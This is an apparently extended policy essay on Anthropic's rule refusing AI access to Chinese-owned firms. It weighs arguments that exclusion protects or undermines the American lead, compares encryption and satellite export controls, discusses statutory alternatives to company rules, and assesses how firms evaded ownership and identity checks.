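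In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains why he expects responsible practices to spread. When recruits join Anthropic because of some practice, the company asks them to tell the companies they turned down about it, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This "Race to the Top", as he calls it, may work well for safety research, which recruits admire and competitors can copy at modest cost. Refusing customers is different, because every firm that Anthropic turns away becomes a possible sale for OpenAI or Google, which gives them more reason not to follow.

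### What should happen if the argument is right

If access to Claude matters as much as Anthropic thinks, an excluded firm, such as a Chinese-owned software company in Singapore, should release products later than its locally owned competitors, use a weaker model, or pay a middleman extra for access. If such firms switched to another model within weeks with no noticeable loss, that would count against the argument.

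Evasion makes it harder to test whether exclusion protects the American lead. An excluded firm that keeps using Claude through false accounts won't slow down, and its progress would show that the rule doesn't work in practice, but not whether access is valuable. A growing American lead would also be hard to attribute to exclusion. The scenario in *2028* with a lead of 12 to 24 months assumes tighter chip controls, less distillation and faster adoption of AI in democracies, so it can't isolate the effect of refusing customers because of their owners.

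If the Race to the Top works, other sellers should also adopt the rule. Fourteen months after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI still published only a location test, which is evidence against competitors copying the rule voluntarily. In December 2025 Chhabra asked Congress and the administration to consider restricting access across the whole sector for companies headquartered in China and other countries of concern. If competitors later adopt the rule because the government requires it, that would fulfill Chhabra's request, but the Race to the Top wouldn't be the reason they adopted it.

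## The case that exclusion strengthens Chinese developers

Critics of exclusion think it strengthens the competitors it aims to hold back. They argue that a company that can't buy an American model will buy or download another one, and its money and experience will then help that model's developer. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) gives the fullest version of this argument. Alvin Graylin is a fellow at Stanford, and Jon Rosenwasser is a former chief financial officer of the American intelligence community.

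Most people who argue that exclusion strengthens Chinese developers were writing about the Commerce Department's directive of June 12, 2026, a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. The department lifted the directive less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The directive cut off German banks and Japanese carmakers, which Anthropic's ownership rule doesn't exclude, so an argument against the directive doesn't necessarily apply to the rule.

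### From a refused customer to a stronger rival

The argument starts with guaranteed demand, since a Chinese supplier doesn't need the better product to win a customer that American sellers refuse. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* applies this reasoning to chips, arguing that export controls shut American suppliers out of the top end of the world's biggest chip market and let Chinese chips take their place.

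The extra customers matter because training a model costs the same however many people use it. Suppose a Chinese developer spends $100 million on training, and each business customer brings in $1 million more than it costs to serve. With 80 customers, the developer loses $20 million. If exclusion brings it another 40 companies that would have preferred Claude, it makes $20 million, which it can spend on its next model.

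Jamison (2026) argues in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, that a model with more users gives its developer more data and feedback for improving it, and attracts more related software and expertise. He adds that once export restrictions create alternative suppliers, those suppliers tend to stay. Lifting the restrictions may therefore not bring the customers back.

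The improved models then compete in countries where no exclusion applies. Graylin and Rosenwasser think American chip controls have already had this effect, by pushing China to build cheaper, open technology and give it away. They report that on OpenRouter, a large model router, Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) points out that such models only need to be useful and available, not better than OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

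The OpenRouter figures are weaker support than they look. People who use a router have chosen to shop around, so they probably care more about price than most customers do, and a cheap model would have attracted them with or without export controls. Also, the second figure covers only the top models, so the two percentages may not be comparable.

Open release also limits the revenue and usage data that Chinese developers gain from refused customers. If a Chinese-owned company in Singapore downloads Alibaba's Qwen model and runs it on its own servers, Alibaba receives no payment and sees none of the company's requests. Refused customers help fund a Chinese developer and improve its models mainly when they pay it to run the model for them or buy something else from it, such as cloud services.

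Meanwhile, the American developer has lost a sale. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran the Commerce Department's export controls, calls China the American high-tech industry's best customer and its biggest threat. Companies need the revenue to develop their next products, but the sales help China catch up. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025), a think-tank report that models semiconductor export controls, finds that they reduce chipmakers' revenue, employment, and capacity to invest in research.

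Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, agree that current controls weaken American firms' incentive to invest, but they also write that American chips helped Chinese developers catch up. This complicates the account of Graylin and Rosenwasser, who note that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening chip restrictions. To the extent that American chips helped, the gap narrowed because those chips reached China despite the controls, rather than because the controls created demand for Chinese chips.

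An American seller who refuses Chinese-owned customers also learns less about how they use AI. Anthropic could detect the espionage campaign of September 2025 because the hackers were using Claude Code. If they had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no American developer would have seen their requests. This is a drawback of exclusion, but probably a small one, because a company is unlikely to use Claude under its own name for anything it wants to hide.

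### What carries over to an ownership rule

Much of the criticism in the summer of 2026 was about the reliability of American suppliers. In an article for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, James Lewis argues that the sudden ban damaged American companies' brands and led European and Asian customers to look for less erratic suppliers. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite Sakana, a Japanese developer that advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

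This part of the argument mostly doesn't apply to a rule about Chinese ownership. A German bank with no Chinese shareholders has little to fear from such a rule, though it might still worry that Anthropic will change it. A firm that is 40% Chinese-owned would be sensible to line up a second supplier.

Graylin and Rosenwasser report that foreign-born people make up as much as 70% of the technical staff at leading American developers, so a ban on foreign nationals locks many of the engineers out of their own models. An ownership rule doesn't have this effect because it applies to customers, not to the developer's employees.

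The reaction to the directive is also poor evidence about ownership rules. The Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 a day after the letter, and Washington Examiner's *America’s AI edge is trust. China is betting we’ll squander it* (2026) reports that Z.ai's shares rose by as much as 48%. Training a near-frontier model takes much longer than a day, so the directive could have affected the release's timing and advertising but not the model itself. Investors may have expected Z.ai to gain customers, although some of the rise in its shares was presumably due to the model's quality.

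An ownership rule also guarantees Chinese developers some demand, but less than one might expect. American developers already refuse customers located in mainland China, and FDD (2025), which supports export controls, argues that Beijing's own censorship and data rules are the main barrier to foreign AI there. The only additional customers an ownership rule excludes are therefore Chinese-owned firms outside China. As long as Anthropic is the only developer with such a rule, those firms can use GPT or Gemini instead of Chinese models.

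Chinese suppliers can count on demand from excluded customers only if all the leading American developers refuse to serve them. The argument is therefore much stronger if exclusion becomes a rule for the whole sector, as its supporters want.

Jamison might accept an ownership rule anyway. He distinguishes between denying advanced capabilities to strategic rivals and cutting off everyone else, and thinks restrictions can make sense where adversarial governments are involved. That exception clearly covers a Chinese defence supplier, but it might not cover a Shenzhen-owned shopping app, and he doesn't say how he would treat one.

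China has announced two or three programs that, according to Lewis, find software vulnerabilities about as well as Mythos. He asks what the United States is denying China if China already has this capability, an objection that applies to any form of exclusion. The question is fair, but it is in tension with the guaranteed-demand argument, because a developer that has already caught up has less need of customers who come to it only because they have no choice.

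An ownership rule could also push some firms closer to the Chinese state. An article in Lawfare argues that export controls make Chinese firms more dependent on the state for resources, and so more inclined to follow its priorities. For example, a founder who keeps her headquarters in Shenzhen but builds a business in Singapore may hope to rely less on Beijing. If American suppliers refuse her because of her headquarters, she has fewer alternatives to Beijing's help.

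### Encryption and satellites

Reinsch lists encryption and commercial satellites among the technologies in which strict American controls drove buyers to other suppliers.

In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Under rules issued in 1996, companies could export products of any strength after a one-time review if the products had a way to recover the scrambled data. For products without one, the rules allowed keys of up to 56 bits during a two-year transition. Longer keys are more secure because each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys an attacker has to try. A foreign bank that wanted a longer key and no recovery feature had good reason to look for a supplier outside the United States.

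US export controls didn't stop foreign companies from making encryption products. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found that development outside the United States was continuing and spreading to more countries. Its survey covered 805 products from 35 countries, according to *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016). But a count of products doesn't show how well they sold, or how many would have existed without the controls.

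American companies also seem to have kept their lead. The Department of Commerce acknowledged that more countries could make sophisticated encryption, but noted that most of them were friendly and that a core group of companies supplied much of the world's cryptography. After the government loosened the rules, the department concluded that American industry would keep its lead in the world market. It was judging its own policy, so it may have been too optimistic. Even so, encryption is better evidence that controls encourage alternatives than that they end the United States' lead. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because a small team can write an encryption program from published mathematics, whereas a frontier model takes a huge number of chips.

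Satellites are a better example for the critics, because American manufacturers' market share did fall. After allegations that American firms had given China information useful to its missile program, Congress moved the licensing of commercial satellites from the Commerce Department to the State Department in March 1999 and reclassified them as munitions. Via Satellite (2000) reported that American manufacturers won 75% of the world's commercial geostationary satellite contracts between 1995 and 1999, but only 38% in the first seven months of 2000. The Space Review, which evidently measures the market differently, puts their average share at 83% before the change and 50% after it.

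Manufacturers blamed slow licensing. According to the Los Angeles Times (2000), they complained that even the American-based operator Intelsat was turning to more reliable suppliers. CSIS's *The Myth of ITAR-Free* recounts that some European manufacturers advertised satellites as free of American export controls. Sakana later advertised its model in much the same way.

It is less clear how much of the fall was due to the rule. The State Department also blamed stronger competition and technical faults in American satellites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*. SpacePolicyOnline's *AIA* reports a trade association's estimate that the rule cost American manufacturers $20.8 billion between 1999 and 2009. That is about $2 billion a year, or roughly a fifth of the world's revenue from making satellites in 1999, which was just under $10 billion.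 The estimate seems high, given that the industry had other problems.

The satellite rule grew out of concern about China, but it also put other foreign buyers through munitions licensing, and the main American manufacturers' biggest rivals were European. It is therefore a good precedent for the June directive. An ownership rule would do similar damage only if proving ownership took ordinary customers nearly as long as getting a munitions licence.

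### American suppliers of listed Chinese firms

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, bears more directly on an ownership rule because it examines controls on named Chinese companies. BIS lists foreign organisations that American firms may supply with certain items only under a licence or other extra conditions. The study matched the Chinese companies on these lists with their American suppliers.

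For each round of listings, the researchers followed the affected suppliers from three years before to three years after. They compared these suppliers with American firms of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China, but not to a listed company. This helps separate the effect of a listing from events that hit all exporters to China, such as the tariffs of 2018 and 2019.

Suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5% in the 20 trading days after a listing, relative to what general market movements would predict. The estimated loss was $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion for all 156 suppliers in the sample. These figures measure market value, which reflects what investors expect over many years, not lost sales. The suppliers' revenue also fell by 8.6% and their workforce by 6.6%, relative to the comparison firms.

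Over the next three years, the suppliers did not replace the lost customers, either at home or in friendly countries. They also ended 50% to 75% more relationships with Chinese companies that were not on the lists, and started 60% to 68% fewer new ones with Chinese customers. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that suppliers feared that more firms would be listed, or that unlisted Chinese firms would pass goods on to listed ones.

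The listed Chinese companies adapted better. They took on new Chinese suppliers, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Non-American firms that already supplied them earned more revenue, especially those in countries allied with the United States. The Dutch company ASML, for example, sold chipmaking machines to Chinese customers for years before the Dutch government restricted those exports.

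This is strong evidence for the first part of the critics' argument, that excluded customers find other suppliers and the American sellers lose money. Evidence for the later steps is thinner. Crosignani and colleagues didn't test whether the new Chinese suppliers improved or went on to win customers abroad, though they cite a study by Han, Jiang and Mei that found American controls boosted innovation in China. Crosignani and colleagues also found no significant fall in the American suppliers' capital expenditure. This makes it less likely that lost sales leave too little money to develop the next generation of products, although capital expenditure is not the same as research spending.

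Most of the affected suppliers sold electronics and industrial machinery. Anthropic should be able to replace lost business more easily than they could, because it can use the same servers for other customers. But refused customers should also be able to switch suppliers sooner, because a software company can change models more easily than a phone maker can redesign a product around a different chip.

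### Would China have done it anyway?

Supporters of exclusion can reply that the Chinese government wanted a self-reliant technology industry regardless of what American companies sold. It released its industrial plan, Made in China 2025, in 2015, seven years before the Commerce Department's chip controls of October 2022.

Graylin and Rosenwasser themselves provide some of the best evidence for this reply. After Washington approved limited exports of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing tried to steer demand to Chinese chipmakers by discouraging Chinese developers from buying it, even though it was better than the domestic chips available to them. Graylin and Rosenwasser use the episode to argue that China isn't racing towards artificial general intelligence at any cost. But the episode also means that Beijing can guarantee demand for Chinese suppliers without American exclusion.

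This weakens the critics' argument but does not refute it. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes China as trying to localise nearly every major part of its chip supply chain in the face of American-led controls, and the controls may well have sped up Beijing's existing policy. Beijing probably also has less influence over purchasing abroad. At least some of the foreign subsidiaries that used Claude before the ownership rule must have preferred it to a Chinese model.

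New customers are also of limited use to a developer that lacks the chips to serve them. In congressional testimony in June 2026, David Feith cited leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek who had described access to advanced chips as the major constraint on their ambitions. If they are right, guaranteed demand might let a Chinese developer raise its prices but would do less to speed up its research while chip controls hold. Open-weight models avoid this constraint abroad because the customer provides the chips, but the developer may then earn nothing from that customer.

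### Predictions

If the critics are right, firms that lose access to Claude should move mainly to Chinese models and pay Chinese companies to run them. Chinese developers should then improve faster at the work these customers bring, such as coding, and begin to take business from American developers in countries the exclusions don't cover. Jamison's account also implies that many of the customers Anthropic refused would stay with their new suppliers even if it dropped its rule.

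The argument assumes that refused firms will switch to Chinese models, so it fails if most of them go to OpenAI or Google. It would also be much weaker if they switched to Chinese models but only downloaded the weights, because the developers would then gain users without much revenue or feedback.

Growth in the use of Chinese models doesn't by itself show that exclusion strengthens Chinese developers. Lewis notes that Chinese AI has customers even in the United States, and an ownership rule gives American-owned firms no reason to switch. A better test would compare Chinese-owned firms in a city like Singapore with locally owned firms of similar size in the same business, before and after the September 2025 rule. If both groups took up Chinese models at the same rate, price would be the more likely explanation. If both groups had used Claude at similar rates before the rule and the Chinese-owned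 firms switched much faster after it, exclusion probably did push them towards Chinese suppliers.

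## The case for public law in place of company rules

Some writers care more about who decides whether Chinese-owned firms get access to frontier models than about the decision itself. They want general law to settle the matter. Some think a company's own rule is too weak, because the customers it refuses can buy from a competitor. Others think company rules and one-off government orders are both too arbitrary, because outsiders cannot predict or contest them.

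### How much demand a refusal denies

Suppose an American developer refuses Chinese-owned customers who would have spent $100 million a year on its models. Let s be the share of that demand that equally capable sellers serve instead, and e the share of the rest that evades the rule, for example through false accounts. The share of demand truly denied is then:

(1 − s)(1 − e)

In an invented example, the excluded customers have $100 million to spend, s is 0.8 and e is 0.3. Competitors take $80 million. Customers who hide their identity still spend $6 million of the remaining $20 million with the developer. The other $14 million, or 14% of demand, goes unserved. If every equally capable seller refuses the same customers, s falls to zero and the unserved share rises to 70%.

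A developer acting alone can't raise the denied share much. Halving evasion from 30% to 15% would raise it only from 14% to 17%, and catching every evader would raise it to 20%. So a company that wants exclusion to work has much more to gain from rules that bind its competitors than from policing its own accounts.

The company that refused these customers also has a commercial reason to want its competitors bound by a general rule. The rule would not bring the customers back, but it would take $80 million a year away from the competitors. The company has this reason whether it cares about national security or only about its market position.

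The 70% figure is probably too high, because it assumes that evasion stays at 30%. A firm that can no longer buy GPT has more reason to get Claude under a false name, and if evasion rose to 50%, the denied share would fall to 50%. American law also doesn't bind Chinese developers. If their models became good enough to serve 40% of the refused demand, and evasion stayed at 30%, the denied share would be 42%. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that open models are six to nine months behind the frontier. On that estimate, a law would mostly delay a customer's access to a given capability.

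The formula also measures how much customers spend, not how dangerous they are. A state hacking group may spend very little, yet it is more likely than a shopping app to evade the restrictions.

Government orders aimed at one company have the same weakness as company rules. When the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, it reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, describes the department's reversal as a sign that such restrictions are hard to sustain while similar capabilities are available elsewhere. That may partly explain the reversal, but Anthropic had also agreed to additional safeguards.

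Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes two ways to decide when a model needs controls. An incremental-risk approach controls a model only if it lets an adversary do something that other available models don't, so a high value of s counts against control. A capability-based approach controls any model with a sensitive capability, even if other available models have it too. Hoefer thinks critics underrate the second approach, because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. This is only partly true of access to a closed-weight model, since the seller can close an account but can't recall the answers it has already sold.

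### Why competitors don't simply agree

The leading American developers could in principle raise the denied share without a new law by agreeing to refuse the same customers, but such an agreement among competitors risks breaking antitrust law. Senators sought a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but a narrow exemption might not cover a shared refusal to sell.

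Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies share information to detect distillation attempts that break their terms of service. This cooperation should reduce evasion, but each company can still choose to serve a Chinese-owned firm that applies openly.

Anthropic has asked for binding rules since it introduced its ownership test in September 2025. In the same announcement, it called for strong export controls and a "collective commitment" to prevent misuse by authoritarian adversaries. A year later it left the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association whose members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, because ITI was trying to keep three export-control bills out of the defence bill. *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026) reports that ITI thought the bills would hurt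 American dominance in world markets.

All three bills deal with chips or the machines that make them, so they wouldn't stop OpenAI from selling GPT to a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore. Nvidia would lose customers under these bills, but Anthropic would lose few sales because it doesn't sell chips. The episode is good evidence that Anthropic wants public rules on technology for China, but it doesn't show how other developers would react to a law on model access.

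Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that people will get around any single point of control. It suggests that the United States and its partners should layer limits on the computing power available for training, on who may query a model and at what scale, and checks on who reaches frontier systems through the cloud. An adversary would then have to get past all of them.

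If each layer stopped 70% of attempts, and getting past one made it no easier to get past the others, only 2.7% would get past all three (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). More would get through in practice, because a limit on training doesn't affect a firm that only wants a model's answers, and a convincing front company might pass both the developer's check and the cloud provider's. Chatham House also warns that separate national regimes leave gaps between jurisdictions, so by its reasoning even a good American law would be incomplete.

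### Arbitrary power over access

The complaint about arbitrariness applies first to the companies' rules. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, notes that developers have set up their own tiers of access to their most capable models. It asks who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and what those denied access can do about it. A Singapore software firm with a 45% Chinese shareholder could ask the same questions about Anthropic's ownership rule, which leaves "control" undefined.

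An unfair refusal does a firm limited harm as long as other sellers will serve it. Company rules are weak because refused firms can go elsewhere, but if the law closes that gap, a mistaken refusal would do more harm by cutting the firm off from every American frontier model. Such a law therefore needs clearer criteria than a company's terms of service do, and a proper appeals process.

Most writing on arbitrary power is about the June directive, which concerned foreign nationals rather than Chinese owners. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* says Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, and that the public has never seen the criteria. The department lifted the controls after a private negotiation in which Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models.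 Other developers can't easily tell from this what they must do to avoid the same treatment.

The department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence and takes effect at once. S&P Global quotes BIS's under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, as saying such letters don't necessarily go through the interagency process that licences do. Hoefer worries that individual decisions like this one accumulate until they work like a rule that nobody has proposed or invited comments on.

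Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, argues in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that because the United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, the government can regulate AI companies effectively only through "ad hoc legal contortions" such as export controls. This leaves companies exposed when policymakers change their minds. Froman doesn't propose a particular law, and he expects a solution to be difficult and take a long time.

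The Stimson Center adds that officials can use rules on access as political leverage over the industry. The directive came after a public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military use of Claude, which makes it reasonable to suspect this motive but doesn't prove it. Officials said they acted because researchers had found a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. But in October Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). If officials see the controls as a way to secure cooperation in general, a company can't be sure that meeting security requirements will be enough.

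But the Stimson Center thinks that restricting access concentrates power in a few companies and agencies. It calls for more government effort to repair vulnerable software rather than for a better exclusion law. Even a statute with clear criteria could concentrate power in this way.

Some people who do not want more regulation also disliked the directive. Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, who disagree with Anthropic's regulatory strategy, called the intervention "horrible for the broader AI ecosystem", according to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*. In August, five Democratic senators asked the administration for its criteria, its legal authority and an appeal process. The U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) also requests consistent treatment of developers whose models have comparable capabilities. Equal treatment would be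 fairer to developers and would stop customers from moving to a seller the government had not restricted.

### What a statute could require

The Atlantic Council article gives the most detailed proposal. The Commerce Department would publish the capabilities that trigger a review, how severe a problem has to be, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal. Congress would then put these criteria into law. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that already tests frontier models, would do the safety reviews, and BIS could restrict a model only on the basis of the center's written finding.

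In an emergency, the government would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before suspending public access to a model. Congressional committees would receive the finding within 48 hours, and the suspension would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence. These rules would still have allowed the government to restrict Fable 5, but Anthropic could have contested the evidence through an appeal instead of negotiating in private.

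Amodei proposed something similar two days before the directive. He wanted the government to have the power to block a model after third-party testing, but only for four specified risks and with protection against political favouritism. Both proposals address whether a model is safe to release, not which customers may buy it.

A law on customers would have to name the countries it covers and settle the questions about control and indirect ownership that Anthropic's rule leaves open. The Singapore firm could then challenge a seller or an agency that misapplied the law.

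### Delay and bargaining

One objection to relying on public law is that Congress is slow. The three chip bills had bipartisan support, but Congress had not passed them by early December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Senator Tim Scott had just given the last approval needed to add them to the defence bill. A law on model access written from scratch would take longer, and developers would release several new models in the meantime.

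The Atlantic Council replies that the administration can publish criteria at once and Congress can make them durable later. Congress can also set the procedure and leave decisions about individual models and customers to an agency that can act within hours, although the more it leaves to the agency, the more of the original problem comes back. Until a law passes, companies can keep their own rules.

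The government can also give up its rules in trade negotiations. BIS's Affiliates Rule, which extended restrictions on listed companies to firms in which they hold at least a 50% stake, took effect on September 29, 2025. BIS suspended it six weeks later, on November 10, as part of a trade deal with China, according to Husch Blackwell's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China*. Anthropic's ownership rule, announced the same month the Affiliates Rule took effect, stayed in force.

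This is a strong objection to relying on agency rules but a weaker one to relying on a statute, which a president can't suspend merely because it is inconvenient in a negotiation. One of the chip bills, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress and wait for a review period before approving exports of certain chips to adversaries. But if a statute lets the president grant waivers freely, China can bargain for the waivers instead. Company rules aren't permanent either, since Anthropic's shareholders may one day prefer the revenue from the excluded customers.

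### Compliance costs and self-interest

Large sellers can afford to comply with rules that small ones can't. Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser, argues in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) that Amodei's proposals would protect Anthropic from competition, because a ten-person start-up couldn't pay for independent testing or a compliance department. Miller is writing about safety testing, chip controls and open models, but the same argument applies to checks on customers. If checking who owns each customer cost every seller $2 million a year, that would be about 0.006% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its rate in the first half of 2026, and 20% of the revenue of a start-up with $10 million in sales.

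A law could reduce this problem by applying only to models trained with very large amounts of computing power, the kind of threshold Amodei proposes for testing. Few ten-person companies train such models, but many small companies resell them or build products on them. Those companies would need an exemption or a simple way to rely on the developer's checks. Company rules already burden them, since Anthropic holds them responsible for their own users.

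A company can also call for regulation as a respectable way to seek protection from competitors. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's proposals would revive accusations that Anthropic wants strict rules to lock in its dominance. Fudan University analyzed those proposals and Anthropic's response to the directive, looking for the commercial interests behind the company's policy positions. Michael also questioned companies that ask the government to stop them so that competitors don't get there first.

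The suspicion that an AI company wants a law against serving foreign adversary-owned customers only to hurt its competitors is hard to dismiss, because a company that sincerely wanted to deny China access would ask for the same law. Anthropic adopted its ownership rule before anyone required it to and accepted the lost sales, which is some evidence of sincerity. But since it has already given up those sales, it would lose little more if the rule became law.

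Anthropic's motives are a good reason not to let it write the law's definitions, though they don't determine whether the law is a good idea. A public rulemaking would let OpenAI, Google and the excluded firms challenge Anthropic's evidence and propose a narrower rule, such as one that barred sales to defence suppliers but let games studios buy older models. These companies can't do that when Anthropic changes its terms or when an official sends a letter.

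## Whether customer checks keep excluded firms out

An ownership rule keeps out only the firms whose owners the seller can identify, and a firm that badly wants access has good reason to hide its owners. Reporting from 2026 leaves little doubt that people at large Chinese companies kept using Claude after Anthropic adopted its rule. It is much less clear how heavily they used it, or how many smaller firms gave up.

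### How a seller finds an owner

An AI provider can start checking who owns a customer by looking it up in a company register. Anyone can buy the official profile of a Singapore company, which names its shareholders. If the only shareholder is a company in Shenzhen, the check takes minutes. If it is a Cayman Islands company, the provider usually can't trace ownership any further, because the Cayman register doesn't show shareholders to the public. Most American states don't ask for shareholders' names when a company registers.

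Some countries also keep registers of beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company. Britain's register generally names those with more than 25% of the shares or votes, but an exclusion rule may add smaller stakes together. Three Chinese investors with 20%, 20% and 15% of a start-up would not appear on the register, though together they own 55%.

Commercial ownership databases combine registers, stock exchange filings and other records from many countries, so a seller can trace a chain of companies without searching each register. Using them is probably the only practical method for a seller with hundreds of thousands of business customers. But the databases have the same gaps as the registers, and a sale of shares can take months to appear in them. They also don't contain private shareholders' agreements, which often determine who controls a joint venture.

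Payment and network signals are quicker to collect. According to The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026), Anthropic blocks payments from Chinese banks and looks for signs of where a user's computer really is. These signals help enforce a location test, but a Shenzhen-owned software firm in Singapore would pass that test because its Singapore bank account and internet address are genuine.

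A passport shows the holder's citizenship, but not where she lives now or who owns her employer. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a help page for customers, asks an organisation for its legal name, address and registration number, and asks the person completing the check for photo identification. It doesn't ask for a list of shareholders. Anthropic can look up the registration number in company registers, but those registers have gaps.

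When a firm buys Claude through a cloud provider, the provider has the contract and the billing records, so Anthropic may know much less about the customer. The provider may have no reason of its own to ask about ownership, since a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore can lawfully rent ordinary servers.

### What the Financial Times found

The best evidence that excluded firms still get access is a July 2026 Financial Times report that Chinese companies were using Claude through overseas subsidiaries, cloud providers and other workarounds. One of these companies was Ant, the Alibaba affiliate that runs the payment app Alipay. According to OODA Loop's summary of the report, *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*, Ant gave employees corporate Claude accounts through a company network connected to its Singapore entity.

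ByteDance did not provide access itself, but five of its employees told the newspaper that in 2026 the company began letting engineers claim personal Claude subscriptions as expenses. Other companies used foreign subsidiaries to get Claude through Microsoft's Azure cloud.

Better ownership data would have helped in only some of these cases. Ant's connection to its Singapore entity is well known, so if the accounts were in that entity's name, a simple search should have revealed the problem. ByteDance's engineers subscribed as individuals, so there was no business account whose ownership could be checked, though a check on their location or identity might have caught them. With Azure, much depended on what Microsoft asked its customers and what it passed on to Anthropic.

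The practices Chinese firms used to access Claude broke Anthropic's terms but reportedly not American or Chinese law, according to *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026). Losing an account does little to deter a company that had no right to it.

Anthropic replied that it prohibits using Claude in unsupported regions and helping others do so. It said it was the only frontier AI company that restricts sales to Chinese-controlled companies, including subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere, and that it was working with partners to find and ban accounts. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* adds that Anthropic had stepped up action against services that relay requests from China through overseas accounts.

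The summaries of the Financial Times report don't say how many employees had access or how much they spent. Digital Watch's *ByteDance cuts use of Claude after Anthropic blocks China access* reported that ByteDance had stopped using Claude on its own infrastructure and would rely on Chinese models instead. If both reports are right, Anthropic's restrictions partly succeeded, ending the company's official use of Claude but not its engineers' personal use. An engineer can write code with a personal subscription, but ByteDance could hardly use one to run a product for millions of people.

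Access by excluded users extended well beyond two large companies. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, from June 2026, concluded that Anthropic's safeguards "have often failed". It draws on interviews with academics and with engineers at several Chinese technology companies who preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code. The article describes a market in accounts, as well as intermediaries that buy access abroad and resell it in China. Many of these users were in mainland China, so they were also breaking the older location rule.

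Anthropic's share prospectus provides the only large figure, but it is hard to interpret. Customers the company found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). That is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of the $33.242 billion total.

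The figure covers every kind of violation, and the prospectus doesn't identify the customers, so the share from Chinese-owned firms could be large or small. The figure also leaves out violators Anthropic hasn't caught. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that detection takes time and that some users may return through replacement accounts. The company expected the share to shrink after it expanded its detection systems in August and September.

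### Identity checks since April 2026

Anthropic began asking some users for identity documents in April 2026. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* quotes the company as calling them part of its "routine platform integrity checks". An outside firm, Persona, collects a photo of a government-issued document and sometimes a live selfie. One version of the help page describes checks on individuals only, while another also includes organisations.

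The checks cover only some accounts. After two months of checks, Anthropic still knew too little about its users' nationality to comply with the June directive without withdrawing both models for everyone.

Some excluded users did lose access. The Information reported in April that a co-founder of a Beijing AI start-up had been cut off from Claude Code the week the checks began. He didn't know whether the new policy was the cause. Over the weekend he switched to Codex, an OpenAI coding tool that didn't require identity documents.

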